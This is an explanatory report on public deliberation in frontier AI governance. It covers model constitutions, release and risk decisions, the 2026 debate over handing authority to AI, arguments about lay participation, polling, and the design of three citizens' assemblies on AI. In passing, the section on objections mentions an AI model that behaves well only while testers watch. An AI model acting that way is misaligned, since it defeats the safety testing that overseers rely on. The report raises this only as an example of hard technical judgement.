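# Public deliberation on frontier AI decisions, and the intermediaries between developers and the public

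## Which decisions about frontier AI are at stake, and who makes them now?

Public deliberation on frontier AI is the attempt to involve ordinary citizens, and communities such as churches, in decisions that a few companies and governments now make for nearly everyone. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the companies that build them. The best known of those companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and Meta. The political theorist Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026 and that Gemini has more than 900 million. She designs and advocates citizens' assemblies, so she has a stake in the subject, but the figures are the companies' own.

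The affected public is everyone who bears the consequences of a decision, whether or not they use the product or live where a company makes it. It includes a translator who loses work to a chatbot she has never used and a household near a data centre. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77 percent of Americans worried that AI data centres would raise electricity costs.

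### Five kinds of decision

The decisions at stake are which values a company trains a model to have, whether and how to release the model, how much risk is acceptable, how fast to develop AI, and where people may use it.

The first decision is which values and behaviour to train an AI system to have, which developers now set out in a written statement called a model constitution. Anthropic published a new one for Claude on January 21, 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that its content directly shapes how Claude behaves, and it lists several Claude models as co-authors. Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy. A small team inside Anthropic drafted the document.

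OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments gives final approval. The company also argues that greater intelligence will not settle what the document should contain, because many questions about model behaviour have no single morally correct answer. If choosing values is not a technical matter, the staff's technical skill gives them no special claim to do it. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI rewrote the Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, software developers direct their applications inside those limits, and users steer the model within whatever room remains.

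Company executives decide whether to release a frontier model, and in 2026 that decision became harder. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who described an argument over whether to stop releasing new frontier models to the public and keep them for internal use. Holding a model back does not end its effects on outsiders, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Governments can also intervene. The US government did so twice in the five weeks before mid-July to restrict or delay access to frontier models, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

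The companies largely write their own rules on acceptable risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires as a model's dangerous capabilities grow, and in November 2026 OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic made a similar judgement that month when it announced that it did not expect that Claude could safely build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. It is less clear where that limit lies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* sets the announcement beside Anthropic's stock market filing, which reported that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September.

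Law and standards influence decisions about frontier AI but do not fully determine them. The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish procedures for managing AI, which are usually voluntary. These procedures cover how a firm should assess and document risk, but not how much risk it should take on behalf of other people.

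Nobody decides the overall pace of frontier AI development. Each company sets its own pace while watching the others. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) described executives and researchers who felt they couldn't safely slow down alone and were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed.

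The clearest recent dispute over how AI may be used concerned weapons. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded on February 27, 2026, by designating the company a supply-chain risk. A dispute between one supplier and one customer had become a dispute about how far machines should make decisions in war. Fortune (2026) described the episode as a warning about "industrial capture", a future in which a handful of companies working closely with governments control the technology and its safety depends on their incentives and rivalries.

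### What people outside can already do

None of this leaves the public with no means of influence. People can vote, comment, sue and stop buying.

Voters can influence these decisions through their representatives. After Mills's report on unreleased models, Representative Greg Casar urged fellow Democrats to make oversight of the AI laboratories a priority, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. But a vote covers every issue at once, and people in Kenya or Brazil cannot vote for the American officials who supervise most of these companies.

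Commenting on a developer's policies is easy but doesn't guarantee any change. OpenAI invites opinions on the Model Spec and says that many changes since the first version came from public feedback, though its staff choose which comments to act on. A lawsuit can force a company to respond, as OpenAI has had to do since *The New York Times* sued it over copyright at the end of 2023. However, the claimant must have an injury that the law recognises, and a general objection to the speed of AI development does not count as one. Courts also usually act after the harm has occurred.

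Customers can reduce a company's revenue by leaving, but this gives them little influence over a model the company never sells, and people who were never customers don't have this option. Local resistance may prove stronger than any boycott, because a town can refuse planning permission for a data centre. In the survey Castro cites, 57 percent of Americans opposed the construction of a data centre in their community and 14 percent were comfortable with one nearby.

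### What deliberation adds

Deliberation is discussion in which people learn about an issue, hear others' reasons and then reach a considered judgment. It differs from more familiar ways of expressing public opinion.

A poll records what people think when asked, including people who had not considered the question before. A consultation collects views, but participants need not encounter one another's arguments. Landemore draws a similar boundary, counting a large exercise in which each person talks separately to an AI system as consultation and placing the start of deliberation at the point where participants interact with each other in real time. Lobbying is advocacy by people who already know what they want. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the heads of AI companies bringing rival blueprints for superintelligence to Washington in the summer of 2026. Protesters have also made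 up their minds, and they aim to make themselves harder to ignore. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, mentions street protests and booing at American graduation ceremonies that spring. Protest can put a question on the agenda and lobbying can supply real expertise, but neither gives anyone a reason to change sides.

Large populations cannot deliberate all together, so organisers usually convene a mini-public, a small group that deliberates on the population's behalf. They choose its members by sortition, a lottery that is usually adjusted so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex, region and education. An open invitation would mostly attract people with strong opinions and spare time. The best-known form of mini-public is the citizens' assembly, which meets over several days or weekends.

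An intermediary is a person or body that carries information, questions or objections between developers and the public. Mills acted as one when she published the worries of employees who could not speak openly, and the two clergymen who reviewed Claude's constitution may have acted as another, depending on whose concerns they brought. A mandate is what a process is authorised to decide or recommend, together with what the body that convened it must do with the result. Ireland shows why the second part matters. In 2017 a citizens' assembly recommended loosening the country's constitutional ban on abortion, parliament took up the recommendation, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. If parliament had not acted, the assembly would have produced only a report. Landemore thinks the methods for public deliberation on AI already exist but the mandate is missing.

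### A scale of influence

The usual yardstick for public participation is *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, published in 1969 by Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US federal urban programmes. The bottom two of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, are ways of managing people under the name of participation. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because citizens may speak but have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification, and an even simpler scale will do for AI.

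| Level | What the public has | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Access to what the decision-maker publishes | Anthropic puts Claude's constitution online |
| Consulted | A chance to give views, which the decision-maker may ignore | OpenAI asks for comments on the Model Spec |
| Advising | Recommendations that the convener has promised to answer | A citizens' assembly reports to a parliament that must reply |
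| Sharing | Part of the decision, so that the convener cannot act alone | Public representatives hold a veto on a company's board |
| Deciding | The decision itself | A binding referendum |

The public's position varies across the five kinds of decision. On model values, it reaches the second level. On release and acceptable risk, it often falls short of the first, since outsiders learned of the debate over unreleased models from employees who talked to a reporter. On weapons, elected officials took part, but on the customer's side.

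### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Public unease was already high. Rose reports that nearly eight in ten Americans consider government action on AI regulation urgent, while trust in both the federal government and technology executives has collapsed. The pope had addressed AI in an encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching. Two episodes made the public's absence from decisions about AI unusually easy to see.

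On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers released a four-sentence statement, *We Must Act Now*. Its organisers were the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, and its signatories included sixteen Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed (Lichtenberg, 2026), and Forbes (2026) soon put the number of endorsements at close to 1,800. The signatories warned that AI could transform the economy more deeply than the Industrial Revolution and in far less time. They called on "economists, policymakers and technology leaders" to build the incentives, guardrails and institutions that would steer AI towards benefiting society.

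Landemore objects that society appears in the statement once, as a beneficiary and not as a participant. She is right about the wording, but it is less clear how much to read into it. Four sentences by economists about economics leave out a great deal, and policymakers in a democracy answer to voters. Still, the organisers found room to name the leaders of the companies, and workers know things that economists don't about many of the questions the organisers raised, such as what work AI should complement and what it may replace.

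The November dispute was about whether people should eventually hand decisions to AI. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), published on November 11, described a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory who saw no alternative to permanent rule by a benevolent machine. On November 22, Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Three days later, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, pass authority to superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than any person. The article also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including one from February that supported turning over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI.

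Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces at length. He called AI government a terrible idea and wrote that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished AI government from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and said his view on the latter was mixed. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Axios, which had published the report, stood by it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

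The evidence on what Anthropic's staff believe is hard to weigh because Mills relied on unnamed people. Most of the Amodei remarks she quoted concern particular fields, but one, from a 2024 essay, describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to their own judgement of what to reward in humans. He said that judgement might derive from human values.

The two camps agreed on more than the headlines implied. Altman said that he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and Amodei wanted AI to answer to "legitimate democratic processes". Amodei added that no single decision-maker should settle how far automation goes, and that society, government, companies and individual consumers would each decide some of it. Neither man offered a procedure in these exchanges for people outside the industry to take part. Amodei came closest when he mentioned that he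 had written about using AI to help citizens aggregate their opinions and find common ground.

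## Why should lay people have a say in technical decisions, and what is the case against it?

A procedure for involving lay people in technical decisions is worth designing only if they should have a say, and many people think they shouldn't. Supporters make four arguments, which rest on different premises and justify different amounts of public power.

### Being affected and bearing risk

The most familiar argument is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and that decisions about frontier AI affect nearly everyone, so nearly everyone should have a say in them. *The Right to AI* (2025) takes the first premise from the democratic theorists Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas, and supports the second by citing AI's influence on loans, university admissions and the political content people see.

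The second premise is hard to deny, but the first is too broad. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a woman choosing among four suitors. Her choice will change all four men's lives, yet none of them has a right to vote on it. A company could make the same argument about its product. The comparison holds fairly well for a chatbot's tone, since people can use something else, but it fails for a release that could help someone build a weapon, because the people at risk can't avoid the danger. Even then, it's unclear how large a say they should have, and voting for the legislators who regulate the company might be enough.

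The argument from consent starts from the narrower premise that nobody may impose a serious risk on others without their consent. Frontier developers impose such a risk, so they need consent. Many people in the field accept that the risk is serious. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. These are guesses, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes prominent researchers with very different views. But even a much smaller probability of such a large harm would be a serious risk.

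Taken literally, the consent premise would forbid driving, since every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them. It would also give each of eight billion people a veto over AI. In 2003 the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed instead that a person has a right not to bear risks that others create, but that society may override this right if the risk belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Pedestrians, for example, mostly gain from road traffic. Applied to AI, this would require developers to share the benefits and submit to fair rules, but not to get everyone's consent. Public deliberation could help decide what counts as fair.

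### Do diverse groups judge better?

Landemore (2013), in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, defends including everyone on the grounds that it improves decisions, not that people have a right to take part. She contends that, other things being equal, "more is smarter". She argues that a group's success at solving problems depends more on how differently its members think than on how able each one is, and that including everyone on equal terms produces the greatest variety of thinking. She concludes that inclusive deliberation followed by a majority vote will tend to produce better decisions than rule by a few. Where a body can't include everyone, she favours choosing its members by lottery.

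She supports the first premise with a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004 under the slogan "diversity trumps ability". *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example in which a problem has four possible answers, and each of three solvers either improves on an answer or leaves it unchanged.

| Starting answer | Value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to | Solver 3 moves to |
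|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

If every starting answer is equally likely, Solver 1 finishes with an average value of 0.75 and the other two with about 0.69, so Solver 1 is the best individual. But Solver 1 gets stuck at b. Solver 2 can move the group from b to c, and Solver 1 can then move it from c to d. Together they always reach the best answer. Ten copies of Solver 1 would also get stuck at b.

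Romaniega objects that Hong and Page build their conclusion into their assumptions. They stipulate that the best solver sometimes fails, that somebody can improve on every imperfect answer, and that the group of top performers consists of copies of one solver, whereas real experts differ from one another. A large enough random group will also almost certainly include the best solver, so the theorem does not compare ordinary people with experts. Hong and Page also assume that all solvers rank the answers in the same order and that nobody ever makes an answer worse, and both assumptions fit politics badly. Romaniega proves the opposite result, that ability trumps diversity, from different assumptions, and concedes that this theorem has no social content either.

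A weaker claim still holds, that a group improves when it adds someone who can make progress where the experts get stuck. A nurse who has seen colleagues accept a chatbot's wrong dose may know something that nobody at the laboratory does. That is a good reason to seat lay people alongside experts on questions where they have such knowledge, but not to let a random group outvote the experts on everything.

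### Developers' incentives

The last argument is that people who profit from a decision tend to play down its risks, and developers profit from frontier AI, so people without that stake should share in the decision. DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* summarises a speech in which Claudia Chwalisz, founder of DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, said that the people who build these systems are often the ones trying to write the rules. In September 2026, for example, President Trump announced that AI executives had agreed at a White House lunch to police their own industry through voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

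Incentives don't explain everything developers do, since some of their leaders have called for a slowdown that would cost them money. Outsiders have interests too. A translator may want to protect her job, and a patient may want a new drug quickly. The argument is also only a case for independence, which a regulator or an auditor could provide. Sortition, or selection by lottery, adds some protection against capture, because a company can court a regulator for years but can't court people who haven't been chosen yet.

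### Objections and replies

Critics of lay participation argue first that the public lacks the necessary knowledge. They say it takes years of training to judge whether a safety test would catch a model that behaves well only while testers are watching, and they see no reason to put such questions to people without that training. Many Americans report limited knowledge of AI. When Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked adults in March how much they felt they knew about it, 45 percent chose "a great deal" or "a good amount", and 53 percent chose "just some" or "hardly anything".

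One reply is that experts' knowledge also has gaps. Lund and Teel (2026) observe in *AI Literacy* that most people who design large language models do not fully know how they work, and they want AI education to prepare people to take part in governing AI. The 2025 survey on expert disagreement found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about the subject worried least. This weakens the claim that machine-learning skill qualifies someone to judge catastrophic risk, but it doesn't show that outsiders would do better.

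A stronger reply is that people can learn. In a British poll by Nesta, an innovation foundation, 34 percent of respondents opposed AI in social care and 29 percent supported it. Nesta also ran workshops on Magic Notes, a tool that writes up social workers' meetings. After discussion, 74 percent of participants thought its benefits outweighed its risks, according to Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025). The poll asked about a whole field and the workshops about a single product, so the difference between the results doesn't measure the effect of learning. The workshops do show that lay people can reach a definite view of a particular tool. But participants who learn a subject in a few hours depend heavily on what the organisers tell them, which is why critics worry about who writes the briefing.

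Others object that elected governments already hold the mandate. Voters chose them, can remove them, and gave them the power to make companies obey, whereas nobody elected a panel drawn by lottery or can vote it out. Citizens who dislike an administration's handling of AI can vote against it, and Claims Journal reported that many candidates from both American parties were running against AI expansion before the 2026 midterms. But that remedy does nothing for people in other countries. The objection is strong against a mini-public with binding authority, but much weaker against one that advises a legislature, which keeps the decision and remains accountable to voters.

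The philosopher Cristina Lafont supports deliberation but objects to giving mini-publics the power to decide. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she points out that their advocates promise a group that both mirrors the population and filters opinion, so that members end up with better-informed views than they started with. If the filter works, the members no longer think as the population does. Everyone else must then defer to the conclusions of a few strangers whose learning they did not share and whom they can't hold to account. Lafont calls this blind deference and considers it incompatible with self-government.

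Defenders reply that people already defer to juries and medical regulators. But a jury decides one case under laws that others made, while an assembly on AI might choose the rules for everyone. A better reply is to have assemblies inform the public instead of deciding for it. Lafont herself welcomes mini-publics that challenge a majority view or alert people to a neglected issue, because the rest of the public can examine their reasons and still disagree. The Irish assembly on abortion fits this model, since voters made the final decision in a referendum. An AI company that asked 200 people about its model's values and then announced that the public had decided would be expecting everyone else to defer to those 200, which is what Lafont fears.

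The political scientist Lynn Sanders doubts that participants deliberate as equals. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), she drew on studies of American juries in which men and people with high-status jobs talked more and had more influence. Deliberation also rewards calm, general and well-organised speech, which educated people practise at work. A group can therefore reach a conclusion that looks reasoned but mostly reflects who felt entitled to speak. She proposed a larger role for testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to frame it as an argument for the common good.

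Organisers now try to limit the influence of more advantaged members with trained facilitators, small groups and private ballots. Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, James Fishkin and Kyu Hahn (2022) studied 21 deliberative polls, which survey a random sample before and after it discusses an issue, and found that groups did not routinely move towards the views of these members. Fishkin invented the deliberative poll, so he isn't a neutral judge, and the finding applies to carefully moderated events. AI may be a harder subject than most, because one software engineer can silence the rest of the table if they assume that he knows the answer.

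Finally, consultation takes time, and delay can also harm people. A patient who could have had a cure two years earlier did not consent to waiting, just as others did not consent to the risks of AI. The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, thinks AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort" because badly designed rules could slow innovation and waste productivity gains. Trump opposes slowing down because China might take the lead.

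Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, answers that people would accept the wait. In his team's survey of 933 Australians, 80 percent supported a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut catastrophic risk from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. He adds that distrust slows adoption, since 32 percent cited distrust of AI companies as something that stops people using the technology. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing to a delay, so the 80 percent figure probably overstates people's patience. However, a consultation would last months rather than ten years and could often run while development continues, although some decisions come too quickly even for that.

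### Facts for experts, values for citizens

Many people on both sides accept a compromise in which experts settle the facts and citizens settle the values. Rose proposes that the public define values and priorities while experts handle technical implementation. Chwalisz would have experts determine what is possible and public deliberation determine what is desirable. This division keeps amateurs out of the technical work and gives citizens something important to decide.

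Setting a limit on acceptable risk seems an ideal case for giving lay people a say. Citizens would choose a number, and experts would check whether a model stays below it. British nuclear regulators already use such numbers. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

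Experts have to make judgment calls when they measure the risk of AI. Suppose citizens set a limit of 10 percent on the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and experts use the 2023 survey of researchers to check whether AI is under it. The median answer, 5 percent, is under the limit, but the mean, 16.2 percent, is over it. Choosing between them means deciding how much weight to give the most worried researchers, and no further fact about AI settles that.

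The unit used to compare risks also matters. Noetel compares a flight's 1-in-30-million risk of death with forecasters' estimates of a 2 to 12 percent risk of AI catastrophe by 2100. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, 2 percent is about 1 in 3,700 a year. If the catastrophe would kill her, a woman who flies once a year faces about 8,000 times as much risk from AI as from flying, while a woman who takes 100 flights a year faces about 80 times as much. Both calculations are correct, and whoever picks the comparison influences what citizens will find tolerable.

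Developers mostly avoid these numbers. They use capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards, and many measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. If the baseline is the previous model, ten releases that each raise the risk by a modest-looking 10 percent will together multiply it by 2.6. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that "meaningful uplift", the usual phrase for help with making a biological weapon, has no number attached. Engineers who decide what is meaningful are making a value judgement as part of their technical work.

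Citizens' values also depend on facts. Half of Noetel's respondents would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Someone who believes that foreign rivals would build the same system anyway might answer differently, because refusing would no longer remove the risk. A workable process would therefore go back and forth between experts, who would present the range of estimates and the choices behind them, and citizens, who would decide how cautious to be when experts disagree.

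Lay people have little say in these decisions today. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, conclude that it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0 percent for its process of defining tolerable risk, after finding no evidence that the company had asked the public what level of risk people would accept.

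### What the polls show

Polls are the cheapest way to ask the public, and their results on AI are broadly consistent. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found overwhelming support for safety standards and little trust in AI executives. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that most Americans wanted more regulation. A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that most were uneasy about the pace of AI development. Groups with a stake in the outcome also commission polls. *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, and *National Tracking Poll* (2025), from the technology industry association TechNet, appeared within days of each other.

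| Poll and sponsor | Sample and dates | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, a university | 1,202 US adults, 24–27 September 2026 | How much trust do you have in the leaders of AI companies? | A lot or some 24%; not so much or none 74% |
| Same poll | Same | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | Support 86%; oppose 9% |
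| AP-NORC, a news agency and a research centre | US adults, published October 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | Too fast 64%; about right 27%; too slow 8% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, a university centre | 1,320 US adults, 16 June–19 July 2026 | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 68%; about right 22%; too much 8% |
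| Demand Progress, a campaign group | 2,257 likely US voters, 24–25 November 2025 | Do you trust or distrust AI companies to adequately prioritise safety? | Distrust 70%; trust 12% |
| TechNet, an industry association | 1,978 registered US voters, 22–24 November 2025 | Is a single national standard important so that start-ups can compete with bigger companies? | Important 69% |

Many people also distrust governments to manage AI. The Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 44 percent of Americans trust their country to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent have little or no trust in it. In *The UK AI Compass* (Stone 2026), a survey of 2,911 adults in Britain, 80 percent did not trust the government to manage AI, yet 85 percent wanted it to take stronger action.

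In an American survey on the poll tracker kept by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, 72 percent wanted independent experts to run AI safety tests. In Nesta's poll, 52 percent leaned towards requiring public consultation before AI enters public services, while 20 percent thought experts were better placed to decide. These answers fit the compromise between experts and citizens fairly well, though neither poll included a question about who should decide when facts and values overlap.

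Wording can change poll results substantially. TechNet's question included a reason to say yes, and few people object to helping small firms compete. Its poll also found 55 percent of voters optimistic about AI's effect on their lives, in the same week that Demand Progress found 70 percent distrusting the companies. These findings are compatible, and each sponsor could publish the one that suited it. Wording matters even more in questions about tiny probabilities. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), describes a 2023 survey in which a change of wording shifted respondents' estimates of extinction risk by a factor of 750,000.

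Better wording would not turn a poll into deliberation. In the Annenberg survey, 24 percent of respondents had heard little or nothing about AI, but only 1 percent were unsure whether the government had regulated it enough. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent in about four months, and the same respondents' answers in the two waves had a correlation of only 0.55. Some of the movement reflects real changes of mind, and some probably reflects answers that people made up on the spot.

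Polls also let people support conflicting goals without choosing between them. Quinnipiac found that 81 percent put safety before innovation and 69 percent agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal noted that the results did not show which they would favor if forced to choose. A citizens' assembly would have to face that conflict, hear from people who would lose under each option, and give reasons for its choice. But its conclusion would reflect the views of people who had gone through that process, and by Lafont's argument the 1,202 adults Quinnipiac polled would have no obligation to adopt it.

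## How does a citizens' assembly on AI work, and what have those held so far concluded?

A citizens' assembly takes a question from a convener, usually a public body, and returns written recommendations. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 assemblies and similar lottery-based bodies worldwide, on subjects from abortion to town planning. Few of them have dealt with AI, but three of those few left detailed records. Belgium's foreign ministry convened one in 2024, a Swiss university in 2025, and Snohomish County, north of Seattle, in 2026.

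### Framing the question

The convener chooses the question, and that choice limits what the members can achieve. In Snohomish County, the question was how the county government should use AI. The county council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to hold an assembly (HeraldNet, *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*, 2026). The same year, journalists reported that officials elsewhere in Washington state were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy (KNKX, *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, 2026).

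The council can act on the answer to a question this narrow because it controls the county's own software. But the narrow scope frustrated some members. Jessica Rhodes, who works in an elementary school and joined because she was "very against AI", wanted more time on the environmental cost of data centres, but the facilitators kept steering the group back to the subject. She and a few others wrote environmental proposals in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to attach them to the report as an appendix.

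Belgium, at the other extreme, asked its panel how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU explains in *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) that the organisers wanted a general vision because detailed advice might soon be out of date. Petit and Oleart, who observed the sessions, object in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) that the wording took the development of AI for granted, so members had no opening to ask whether it should go ahead at all. A government can also easily welcome a general vision without acting on it.

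### The lottery

Organisers normally choose an assembly's members by a two-stage lottery. They send invitations to a random sample of addresses, then draw the members from the people who volunteer.

*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) gives the fullest figures on recruitment. The assembly, run by the federal technology university in Lausanne, covered French-speaking Switzerland. The organisers sent letters to 7,000 random addresses. Of the recipients, 734 filled in a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of those offered to attend all four days. The organisers drew 40 members from the 177. About one in 40 of the people invited had volunteered, and the volunteers already differed from those who only filled in the questionnaire.

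| Share of each group | Questionnaire only or more (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud, where EPFL is | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| On the political right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The second draw corrected part of this. The organisers set each volunteer's chance of selection so that the group would come close to its targets for age, sex, education and politics. Of the roughly 87 volunteers with a university-level education, 15 (17 percent) got a seat, compared with 25 of the other 90 (28 percent). The final group had eight members under 30, eleven aged 30 to 44, twelve aged 45 to 59 and nine aged 60 or over.

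None of the three conveners set a quota for attitudes to AI. The Swiss organisers could have, since 37 percent of their respondents felt positive about AI, 30 percent neutral and 31 percent negative. But only one in ten people invited answered the questionnaire, and the organisers suspect that its technical subject discouraged people who knew little about AI. A quota based on these answers would reflect the views of people willing to fill in a form about AI. A separate opinion poll with a better response rate would be a safer basis.

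Quotas also can't correct for traits that nobody measured. Suppose 1,000 people without a degree receive a letter, and 200 of them follow AI closely. If 5 percent of those 200 volunteer, but only 1 percent of the other 800 do, the volunteers will include 10 people who follow AI closely and 8 who don't. At that ratio, about 14 of 25 seats reserved for people without a degree would go to close followers of AI, instead of the 5 that would be proportionate, even though the education quota would be met. Something like this probably happened in Switzerland, where the organisers noticed that their members were unusually regular voters.

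The best remedy is to make it easier to take part, so that more reluctant people volunteer. Snohomish paid its members $500 and provided childcare. Its organisers posted 15,000 letters and, according to Barrett and Greene, delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. Belgium paid €320, offered hotel rooms to people who lived far away, and sent half of its 16,200 letters to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances. Even so, 47 percent of its 60 members had been through higher education, against a target of 41 percent.

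Members also drop out. Belgium's assembly lost three of its 60 members, but in Snohomish only 29 of the 40 people selected took part, which undid some of the balancing.

### Learning from experts

During the learning phase, members hear from experts and question them. Organisers should choose experts who disagree, so that members can weigh competing arguments. This is hard to do well, and each of the three assemblies had a problem with it.

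The convener of the Swiss assembly had an interest in its conclusions. A professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory talk and spoke again on the second day, and the center funded the assembly together with a foundation. The members later recommended long-term public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of a recipient. They may well have reached that view independently, since 57 percent of respondents to the earlier survey trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10 percent trusted technology companies. Members also rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. Still, a convener from outside AI research would have removed the doubt about whether EPFL's role influenced the recommendation.

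Belgium's organisers began with demonstrations of 15 AI applications and deliberately gave no definition of AI, so that members would set the direction themselves. Petit and Oleart think the demonstrations ended up defining AI for the members. They counted more than 40 experts, mostly from research, consulting and business, and noted the absence of trade unions and digital rights groups. They also report that the organisers found members too critical of AI in the early sessions and changed the speakers for the last one to "re-balance" the mood. Both observers criticise how the EU uses citizen panels, but that doesn't make the change of speakers a less serious fault.

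Snohomish had a wider mix, including university researchers, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway. Nobody from the county government took part, because the county executive kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Several members complained that they could not question the people they were writing rules for.

Members with no background in AI asked good questions. Al Hleileh, a technology executive who spoke in Snohomish, noticed that they asked what happens to their data when a supplier is sold, and whether they would ever learn that an algorithm had influenced a decision about a permit or a benefit. The questions he usually hears are about procurement timelines, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*.

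### Small groups, drafting and voting

Members do most of the work at small tables, each with a facilitator who shares out speaking time and keeps the discussion on topic. The Swiss members first agreed on their own rules, including confidentiality, and did an exercise on why some people speak more than others. In Snohomish, facilitators had members act out scenes, such as a caller reporting a heart attack to an automated operator that doesn't recognize the emergency.

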